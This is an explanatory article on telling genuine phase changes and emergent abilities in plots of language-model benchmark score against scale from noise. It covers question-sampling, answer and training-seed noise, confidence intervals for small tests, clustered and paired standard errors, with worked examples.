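# Telling phase changes from noise in plots of benchmark score against model scale

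## What does a claim of a phase change in a scaling plot say?

A language model is a program that predicts text using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers often build the same kind of model in several sizes. Researchers compare them by giving each model the same benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and plotting the score against scale. Scale can mean the number of parameters, the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model reads during training) or the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The points, joined from the smallest model to the largest, form a scaling curve. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so equal steps along it multiply the scale by equal factors.

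Many plots of score against scale climb steadily, but researchers have named several other shapes. A threshold, which some authors call a breakthrough or emergence, is a narrow range of scale over which the score rises sharply after a flat stretch. A non-monotonic curve changes direction. It may dip at one size and recover, fall and then climb over a wide range (a U-shape), or climb and then fall (an inverted U). Inverse scaling means that the score gets worse as scale grows. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper from a prize contest for such tasks, reports one score that reversed direction several times within a single training run.

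In one real example, scores on three-digit addition rose from 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters to 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an inverted U on six questions, where a model with 160 million parameters beat both one with 70 million and one with a billion.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) names the diversity of these shapes as a major obstacle to forecasting a large model's performance from small ones. The shapes are also common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). The other 28 fell into five groups: inverse, nonmonotonic, noisy, trendless and breakthrough. These labels can be hard to assign, because a noisy curve with few points can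 look exactly like a nonmonotonic one.

### Emergence as Wei and colleagues defined it

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known definition of a threshold. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend of the smaller models. On a scaling curve, the score stays near chance until scale reaches a "critical threshold", then rises well above chance. They call this change a phase transition.

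In one example from Wei and colleagues, a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models until about 68 billion. They note that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed and depends on training data and other factors. Some of their thresholds also rest on a single model. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answering, only the largest Gopher model (280 billion parameters) beat random guessing, so if that score were wrong, the threshold would have no support.

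*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these jumps as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the scoring rule produces the jump. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci survey the replies in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). Du and colleagues found that jumps on two benchmarks survived under smoother scoring rules. But Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found only gradual curves, some of them U-shaped or wavy, with no sharp threshold on any of the twelve. Their result is evidence against thresholds as a general law, but weaker evidence against a threshold within one model family, because pooling models whose thresholds occur at different sizes would produce a gradual curve.

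### Where researchers draw these plots now

Wei and colleagues could list the parameter count and training compute of each of their models. Companies rarely disclose the training compute of today's closed frontier models, so most new scaling plots use open-weight families, whose parameters anyone can download. The Pythia family is popular because its developers trained every size on the same data in the same order, so the models differ mainly in parameter count.

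*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) draws phase boundaries from consecutive sizes within model families, which gives short curves, since Pythia has eight models and Llama-2 has three. For each pair of neighbouring sizes, it divides the change in score on TruthfulQA by the change on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark. A ratio below −0.1 puts the pair in a "tax" phase, a ratio above +0.1 in a "bonus" phase, and anything between in a "transition". Both changes are differences between two noisy scores, so when the HellaSwag change is small, a slight error can greatly inflate the ratio or flip its sign, which can change the phase assigned to the pair.

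*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) compares only two model sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It deliberately uses the language of physical phase transitions but acknowledges that its data "cannot distinguish a sharp transition from smooth compression". A straight line can be drawn through any two points, so even exact measurements of those two models could not show whether the change between them was sharp or smooth.

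### What physicists mean by a phase transition

Water freezing and iron becoming magnetic are phase transitions. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, describes a phase transition as a change from one behaviour to another. When the change is abrupt, a measurable property called the order parameter jumps. For a magnet, the order parameter is the magnetization, the degree to which the atoms' tiny magnets line up.

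Strictly, no finite object can make such a jump. Kadanoff's argument uses the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, with lower energy when neighbours agree. Everything about the grid's equilibrium follows from one sum,

Z = Σ exp(−H(c)/T),

in which c runs over all possible arrangements of the magnets, H(c) is the energy of an arrangement and T is the temperature. A finite grid has a finite number of arrangements. Each term of the sum is positive and varies smoothly with temperature and magnetic field, so Z does too. The free energy, −T log Z, is then smooth as well, and a smooth function has no jumps. Only an infinite sum can produce one.

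In practice, physicists see a series of curves, one for each grid size. On a small grid, the magnetization changes gradually from negative to positive as the magnetic field changes sign. At low enough temperature, the change is steeper on a larger grid and looks like a vertical step on a very large one. The evidence for a transition is that the curve gets steeper as the grid grows, because a single steep curve at one size could occur without a transition.

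A scaling plot usually has only one curve. Model size is already on the horizontal axis, where a physicist would put temperature or field, so no other variable corresponds to the growing grid. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) makes the similar point that experiments on abrupt changes during training usually have no built-in limit in which the change would become sharp. He therefore asks researchers to rule out measurement and finite-size artifacts, then check whether the transition grows sharper or more stable as they vary the data, network width or compute in a controlled way.

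Zhao also asks for an order parameter, which he defines as a number close to 0 in one regime and close to 1 in the other. He writes that it is most convincing when it is "not the metric being explained". If only test accuracy changes, the benchmark may be responsible for the change. His main example is a small network that learns addition modulo a prime, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network first memorizes the sums it has seen, and much later its accuracy on unseen sums rises sharply. Before that rise, measurements inside the network show a buildup of wave-like features that can solve the problem in general. These features can serve as an order parameter because they are part of the mechanism and researchers can measure them without looking at the test score.

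Few claims of phase changes in language models come with an order parameter. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) proposes one, the coherence of the words that a model with 3.6 million parameters produces after training on Shakespeare. But the paper follows one model over training steps, so it doesn't show what happens between model sizes, and word coherence is still a property of the output.

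Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, use a different standard, under which emergence requires a new internal organization that permits a shorter description of the system. Abruptness is neither required nor enough. They illustrate this with double descent, in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. Ordinary linear regression can produce the same curve under suitable conditions, so the shape alone is not evidence of reorganization. They find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive, because in it the curve's peak coincides with a change in the statistical structure of the network's weights.

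Narita and Miyahara (2026), in *Phase Transitions as the Breakdown of Statistical Indistinguishability*, use a statistical test to detect phase transitions without an order parameter. They take samples from a system at two nearby temperatures and bring the temperatures closer together as the system grows. If the samples remain statistically distinguishable, the two temperatures straddle a transition. The method found the known critical temperature of the two-dimensional Ising model without using magnetization. However, it needs a series of growing systems, and Narita and Miyahara tried it only on that one physics model.

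By either standard, a steep stretch in a scaling plot is at most a reason to look for a phase transition. A weaker claim is that the underlying curve bends where the plot does, but to test even that, we have to specify which curve we mean.

### Three quantities behind one point

A plotted point shows the observed score: the share of the benchmark's questions that one trained model answered correctly. Behind it stands the score that this same model would get on all the questions of that kind that the benchmark could have held. Zhao writes this as an average,

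A = E[m(M, x, y)],

where M is the model, x a question drawn from some distribution of questions, y its correct answer and m the scoring rule. Change the distribution or the scoring rule and A becomes a different quantity. The observed score differs from A because the benchmark holds only some of the questions, and this difference is question-sampling noise.

Further back stands the average of A over many training runs at the same scale. Every run depends on a random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed give two somewhat different models, and this variation is training-run noise. So:

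observed score = average over runs + deviation of this run + error from the questions.

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a team trains one model at each of four sizes, tests each on 100 questions, and gets the results in the top row of this table. Nobody would see the other two rows.

| Percent correct | 1 billion | 3 billion | 10 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
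| Observed score on 100 questions | 52 | 45 | 51 | 63 |
| This model on all such questions | 48 | 49 | 50 | 64 |
| Average over repeated training runs | 48 | 52 | 56 | 60 |

The team reports a U-shape with its bottom at 3 billion parameters. The scores on those 100 questions do form a U, but each of the four models is actually better than the one before. Their true ability barely improves up to 10 billion parameters and then jumps by 14 points, which looks like a threshold. That threshold comes from chance in training rather than from scale. The 10-billion run happened to turn out badly and the 30-billion run well, and a team that repeated the training many times would find a steady gain of four points per step. Noise can also hide a dip that is really there.

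Someone choosing which of these four models to use needs the middle row. A claim of a phase change is about scale, so it depends on the bottom row, which most scaling plots have only one run per size to estimate. Even the average can mislead when outcomes are bimodal, meaning that runs cluster around two separate values. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which every run either learned a skill or failed to, while the probability of learning it rose smoothly with scale. The average therefore rose smoothly too, even though each successful run had made a real jump.

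### The statistical vocabulary

The first step in deciding whether a bend is more than noise is to choose a null model. This is an ordinary explanation that could also have produced the plot, such as a true curve that is flat or rises steadily. For the dip in the table, a simple null model is that the 1-billion and 3-billion models are equally good.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null model is correct. Suppose the two models are equally good and each is tested on its own fresh set of 100 questions. The smaller model will score seven or more points higher about one time in six, so the dip is unremarkable. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn against reading the p-value as the probability that the null model is true. The calculation assumes that the null model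 is true and that every other assumption in the analysis holds. One of those assumptions is that nobody selected the result because it looked striking. A researcher who goes through dozens of benchmarks and publishes the deepest dip violates that assumption, so the calculated p-value no longer gives the correct probability. A large p-value also doesn't show that the curve has no dips.

A confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeatedly computed 95% intervals under valid assumptions, 95% of them would contain the true value. In the example, the interval for the change from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 7, so the data fit both a severe dip and a healthy improvement. Greenland and colleagues call such intervals a best case because they omit any uncertainty that the assumptions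 ignore, which here includes training-run noise.

Professionals also commonly misread these terms. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found misreadings even among people with advanced statistical training.

Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers use it when planning a study, and if power is low, failing to find a dip is uninformative. Studies can disagree even when their power is good. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two teams each have 80% power to detect the same real effect, both will find it at best 64% of the time, and only one will find it 32% of the time.

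## How much can a single score move because of the questions asked?

In the invented example above, the model with 1 billion parameters answered 52 of 100 questions correctly, although its accuracy on all such questions was 48%. An error of four points is normal for a test of that length.

Give each question a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that the questions are independent random draws from a very large pool, and that the model would answer a share p of that pool correctly. The score on one question then averages p. With probability p it lies 1 − p above that average, and with probability 1 − p it lies p below it. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

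p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent quantities add, so the total over n questions has variance np(1 − p). The accuracy is this total divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². That leaves p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Nobody knows p, so researchers insert the observed accuracy instead. A 95% confidence interval then runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, where it takes these values, in percentage points:

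| Questions | Standard error | 95% interval | Value of one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | ±17.9 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | ±9.8 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 2.9 | ±5.7 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3.1 | 0.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | ±1.4 | 0.02 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. Scores far from 50% are somewhat more precise. On 100 questions, the standard error is 3 points at 90% correct, compared with 5 points at 50%. The last column shows the test's resolution, which is the smallest amount a score can change. This is much smaller than the standard error, so the decimal place in a score from 1,000 questions is mostly chance.

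### Two kinds of noise in one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out a framework that later work builds on or argues with. He treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an infinite "super-population" of possible questions. The score on question i is

s_i = x_i + ε_i,

where x_i is the average score the model would get if it answered that question endlessly often, and ε_i is the luck of one particular answer. Luck comes in because a language model usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so it may get a question right once and wrong the next time. If σ_i² is the variance of that luck on question i, the variance of the whole test score is

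(Var(x) + E[σ_i²])/n.

The first term, Var(x), measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model and produces question-sampling noise. The second term is the average variance of repeated answers to the same question and produces answer noise. When a model answers each question once, √(p(1 − p)/n) already includes both, so adding answer noise separately would count it twice.

The balance between the two terms depends on the test. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but their performance varied more between questions. On a task about the validity of logical statements, the pattern was reversed. Asking each question several times would therefore remove more of the noise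 on the logic task.

Suppose the model answers every question K times and the researcher averages the results. The answer-noise term shrinks to E[σ_i²]/K, while the question term stays where it was. Miller works through a case in which the x_i spread evenly between 0 and 1. Integration gives Var(x) = 1/12 and E[σ_i²] = 1/6, so K answers reduce the total variance to (1 + 2/K)/3 of its single-answer value. Two answers remove a third of the variance, four remove half and six remove five-ninths. No number of answers can remove more than two-thirds. On a test of 100 questions, his case gives these standard errors in points:

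| Answers per question | Answer noise alone | Both kinds of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.9 |

If a model answers each of 100 questions six times, the researcher has to compute the standard error from the 100 question averages. Treating the 600 answers as independent results would give a standard error of 2.0 points instead of 3.3.

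On some multiple-choice tests, the model answers in a single token, so the researcher can use the probability it assigns to the correct token as the score. This eliminates answer noise without repeated sampling.

### Why a lower temperature is a poor remedy

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce answer noise, because this may move the noise into the question term, where averaging repeated answers cannot reduce it.

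His first example is a true/false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, the model always answers correctly where that chance was above one half and always fails where it was below. This removes the answer noise but triples Var(x), from 1/12 to 1/4. On 100 questions the standard error is 5.0 points, the same as with a single answer per question at the normal temperature. Repeated answers could reduce it to 2.9 points at the normal temperature, but they can't reduce it at temperature 0.

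In his second example, the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from one third to 1 across the questions. Setting the temperature to 0 raises its accuracy from 67% to 75% and makes Var(x) about five times as large. So the new setting changes the accuracy the researcher is trying to measure, as well as the noise.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same trade-off in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, answer noise was larger than question-sampling noise at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same.

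### Questions that come in groups

The derivation assumed independent questions, but many benchmarks contain groups of related ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. A model that misinterprets a passage may get all the questions about it wrong. If a 100-question test has ten questions on each of ten passages, misinterpreting one passage can lower the model's score by ten points and produce a dip in the scaling curve.

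Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which economists and other social scientists already use:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄).

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions from the same group. The standard error grows if scores within a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, because the products of their deviations from s̄ are then mostly positive. If scores within groups are unrelated, these products roughly cancel and the standard error is close to the one from the ordinary formula.

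Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models. On DROP, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one (1.34 points against 0.44). The factor was 1.88 on MGSM and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Dividing the number of questions by the square of this factor gives the number of independent questions that would provide the same information, which is about 1,000 for DROP's 9,622 questions and about 700 for MGSM's 2,500.

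Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well an old formula from survey sampling predicts this loss. With m questions per group, clustering multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between scores on questions from the same group. Qiu used GSM-Symbolic, whose authors made many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. He ran one small model on it and repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems. When every problem came from a different template, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals had the same width in both cases, and in the second they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

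For those templates ρ was about 0.74, so ten variants per template multiply the standard error by √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8. Grouping increased the error much less on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, where ρ was typically below 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

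Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole groups from the test itself. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and never with a single repository, because differences between groups can't be estimated from one group. He instead estimated ρ from other questions or from earlier systems' results and used that estimate to widen the ordinary interval. On the tests with few groups, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for average accuracy. The adjustment worked less well for pass@16, which counts a question as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

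### Small tests and scores near 0% or 100%

The ordinary formula for standard error fails when accuracy is 0% or 100%. If a model gets 0 of 30 questions right, its calculated standard error is zero, so the confidence interval has no width, as though the model could never answer such a question. This matters for claims of a threshold because the flat part of the curve before the threshold is often close to 0%.

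Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using the ordinary confidence interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. On a real tool-use test with 20 questions, some models' intervals had zero width and others extended past 0% or 100%. They also simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, a common method that resamples the observed questions, also contained the true accuracy less often than intended on small tests.

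They recommend the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. It contains every true accuracy for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that this true accuracy implies instead of the one estimated from the score. Solving that condition gives

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) ] / (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ is the observed accuracy and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The two formulas compare as follows:

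| Correct answers | Ordinary 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.4% |
| 3 of 30 | −0.7% to 20.7% | 3.5% to 25.6% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 50 of 100 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 40.4% to 59.6% |

A score of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true accuracy of 11%. For scores near 50%, the choice of confidence interval formula hardly matters.

A Bayesian interval works about as well. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After k correct answers out of n, the updated probabilities follow a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%. For 0 correct out of 30, it runs from 0.1% to 11.2%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

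All three intervals assume that the questions are independent. On a test of 100 grouped questions, that assumption can make coverage far less accurate than the ordinary formula does, as Qiu's 51% coverage shows. In simulations with small groups of related questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the grouping had the right coverage at every test size.

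### Comparing two models on the same questions

The points on a scaling curve nearly always come from the same benchmark. If that benchmark contains unusually hard questions, all the scores fall together and the shape of the curve barely changes. Each point's error bar includes this shared error, so the bars can overlap even when the difference between two points is clear.

For models A and B tested on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). A paired comparison, which matches the two models' results question by question, subtracts the shared part:

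SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same questions. If every answer is simply right or wrong, Wang's version is easier to use. Let a be the share of questions that only A answers correctly and b the share that only B answers correctly. Then

SE(A − B) = √((a + b − (a − b)²)/n).

Suppose model A gets 60 of 100 questions right and model B gets 52. Their separate 95% intervals overlap widely, running from about 50% to 70% and from 42% to 62%. If the models disagree on only 12 questions, with A right on ten and B on two, the standard error of the difference is 3.4 points, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about 1 to 15 points, which excludes zero. Twelve disagreements are few for a normal approximation, but an exact calculation leads to the same conclusion. If each disagreement were a coin toss, a split at least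 this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. If the models instead disagree on 40 questions, with A right on 24 and B on 16, the standard error is 6.3 points and the interval runs from about −4 to 20, which includes zero. A reader who sees only the two scores cannot tell which case applies.

When A and B have equal standard errors, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference. In his worked example for this correlation, Miller reports a reduction of only a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. This is an arithmetic error, because his formula gives 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12.

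Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one model's score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. But when scores are near chance on tests that a model can guess, such as multiple-choice tests, Wang found noise closer to that of two independent models, presumably because two models' lucky guesses rarely fall on the same questions. Small models often score near chance, so pairing may help least at the left end of a scaling curve, where a threshold or U-shape begins.

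Pairing works best when the models also answer each question several times. Wang gives the example of two models that score about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, their scores must differ by 11 points to give a p-value below 0.05. Either pairing or averaging repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing removes the noise from the questions' shared difficulty, and averaging then reduces the noise from the answers, which is usually most of what remains.

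In a second example from Wang, two training runs started from the same model and were tested on the same 500 SWE-bench tasks. Without pairing, the difference between their scores was indistinguishable from noise. Pairing the results by task put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's result over five consecutive saved versions of each model raised it to 3.5.

Paired comparisons require question-by-question results, which developers often do not publish. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, had only overall scores when he reanalysed nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. He therefore compared the scores without pairing, correcting for the 36 possible comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant, and these three ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points. Chandrahas expects that a paired analysis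 would leave fewer gaps non-significant, since some questions are harder for every model.

### Which questions does the error bar refer to?

If the models and the benchmark are fixed and the scoring gives the same result every time, running the test again would reproduce every point on the plot. If the curve dips at 3 billion parameters, the 3-billion model did worse on those questions, and we need no error bar to say that. We don't know whether the dip would recur on other questions of the same kind.

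NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all questions of that kind. Only answer noise affects estimates of benchmark accuracy (the middle column of the repeated-answers table above), so researchers can make the error as small as they like by having the model answer each question enough times. Estimates of generalized accuracy also contain question-sampling noise, which repeated answers don't reduce.

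The standard error from the start of this section, computed with one answer per question, applies to generalized accuracy and is too large for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) analyzes GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, and shows that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also models the difficulty of each question explicitly, which narrows the intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions.

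Wang would ignore question-sampling noise only where the particular questions are the goal, as with a driving test whose questions are public or a famous unsolved problem. A claim that ability changes abruptly with scale is about more than one benchmark's questions, so it needs the error bar for generalized accuracy. But benchmark authors rarely draw questions at random from a pool, and Miller presents the super-population as hypothetical, so at best the interval covers other questions that the same authors might have chosen in the same way. It does not cover a different subject or style of question, or training-run noise.

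Repeating an evaluation on the same questions does not reveal question-sampling noise. Wang makes this point about plots of score against training steps, where every point comes from the same questions, so the wobble along the curve doesn't include that noise. Likewise, in a plot of score against model size, even a smooth curve may get its shape from the choice of questions, and a dip caused by a few odd questions will reappear each time the same models are tested on them. Testing the models on new questions of the same kind is the direct way to check whether the curve's shape depends on the questions chosen.

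## How much does the score change when the same model is trained again?

If a dip at 3 billion parameters persists on new questions, the 3-billion model really is worse than its neighbours. But the cause may be a bad training run rather than the model's size. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model again, preferably several times, with different initial weights and a different data order each time. The standard deviation of the resulting scores is the usual measure of training-run noise.

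### Ten runs of one recipe

Few researchers have trained a large model repeatedly to see how much its score changes, because training is expensive. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, varying only the initial weights. They saved 21 checkpoints (copies of the model) during each run and tested all 210 on 13 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they computed the standard deviation of the ten scores at every checkpoint and averaged the 21 results.

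They concluded that this standard deviation is generally well below the 95% confidence interval of a single model. However, the figure they give for the interval is its half-width, which is 1.96 standard errors. Comparing it with one standard deviation makes training-run noise look about half as important as it is. Dividing the half-widths by 1.96 puts the two kinds of noise on the same footing (all figures except the number of questions are in percentage points):

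| Benchmark | Questions | Final average score | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard error from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11,313 | 42.7 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
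| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, cloze format | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

The spread between seeds is larger than question-sampling noise on MMLU (about one and a half times as large), BIG-Bench Hard, TriviaQA, MATH and Natural Questions. These five tests have thousands of questions, which keeps question-sampling noise small. On COPA, question-sampling noise is about twice as large as the spread between seeds.

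Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The MMLU scores at the final checkpoint had a standard deviation of 0.49 points. If such scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is about 0.34 to 0.89. That interval just includes 0.37, the size of the other kind of noise, so we can't tell from these runs which is larger at the end of training, but the variation between seeds is too large to ignore.

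MMLU is also an unusual case, because these models scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. In the standard format, the prompt lists four answers and the model picks a letter from A to D. In the cloze format, the prompt lists no options, and Madaan and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each answer. The score rose to 37.5% and the spread between seeds fell to 0.22 points, about half the error from the questions. The models and questions were the same, so training-run noise depends on a benchmark's format as well as its content.

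A scaling plot compares models of different sizes, and each model's score has its own random variation from training. If this noise is similar at two neighbouring sizes, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is √2 times that of a single score. For MMLU in the standard format, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.8 points, so a difference of up to 1.6 points in either direction would be unremarkable. For COPA, the corresponding limit is about 6 points.

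### Better models or luckier questions?

Scores on a fixed test vary between seeds for two reasons. Some runs produce models that are better at that kind of question overall. Equally good models also get different questions right, so their totals on any particular test differ. A longer test reduces the second effect but not the first.

Madaan and colleagues also scored their ten models on 100-question subsets that other researchers had selected to represent the full benchmarks. On HellaSwag, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.21 points on the full test and 2.06 points on the subset. The full test is about 100 times as long, so if the spread came entirely from which questions each model happened to get right, it should be about ten times as large on the subset, or 2.1 points. The observed spread is close to that, which suggests that the ten models had almost the same true ability at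 HellaSwag.

On ARC-Challenge, the same reasoning predicts that the standard deviation would rise from 0.80 to 2.7 points, but it rose only to 1.80. Real differences between the runs therefore probably account for more of the spread there. This check is rough because the subsets were not random samples, but it shows that adding the table's two columns as if they were independent errors would count some of the noise twice.

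### Initial weights and data order

Madaan and colleagues kept the order of the training data fixed, so their results leave out any noise from changing it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested the effects of data order and initial weights on models with 300 million parameters, using five runs for each condition. It measured loss, the average penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources added up independently, varying both would have given 0.0105. Instead, varying either one alone produced about 90% of the spread seen when both varied. A small disturbance of either kind seems to be enough to change the course of training.

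*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight training runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly between runs, and substantial variation remained when the data order was fixed, so the shared data order of the Pythia models does not remove training-run noise. HellaSwag was relatively stable, as it was for the 7-billion-parameter models.

Other repetitions look more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found training largely stable, with some exceptions. But an average over many tasks can be steady while the score on one task moves enough to reverse a conclusion, and most claims of a phase change concern one task. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training on artificial bracket sequences beforehand helps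 a language model. Three runs of a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 points over a set of tasks, but the same runs differed by up to 1.6 points on BLiMP, a test of grammar. The measured effect of the bracket training on BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed.

### Signal, noise and the last checkpoints

Madaan and colleagues also report a signal-to-noise ratio for each benchmark, which is the average final score divided by the standard deviation across seeds. The ratio is 52 for MMLU and only 8 for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics on which the models scored 4%. MMLU's ratio is high because its questions have four options, so models that have learned nothing still average near 25%, and dividing 25 by a small standard deviation produces a large ratio. The higher ratio therefore doesn't show that MMLU is better at distinguishing these models.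 After subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing, the models' average is 0.86 points and the ratio is 1.8.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, define the ratio so that the numerator depends on differences between models. They take models trained with similar amounts of compute, find the largest difference between any two of their scores and divide it by the average score. That is the signal. The noise is the standard deviation of the last few checkpoints of a single run, also divided by the average score:

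signal-to-noise ratio = (max |m_j − m_k| / m̄) / (SD of last checkpoints / m̄).

If every model is guessing, the scores lie close together and the signal is small. One test of the signal-to-noise ratio used models trained on 25 different datasets and measured how often the ranking of small models agreed with the ranking of billion-parameter models. Across benchmarks, the ratio explained 63% of the variation in this agreement, while signal or noise alone explained little. On GSM8K, the ratio for the billion-parameter models was 1.2, and models with 150 million parameters ranked a pair of datasets correctly 46% of the time, no better than chance.

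The new ratio would be about 4 even for 25 equally good models, if their scores varied as much as those of the last checkpoints of one run. This is because the best and worst of 25 random draws from a normal distribution typically lie about four standard deviations apart.

Developers save checkpoints anyway, so measuring the noise among the last checkpoints requires no extra training. To test whether this noise can substitute for the noise between training runs, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with a billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, the checkpoint noise correlated with the noise from initial weights (R² = 0.82) and from data order (R² = 0.86), where an R² of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relation.

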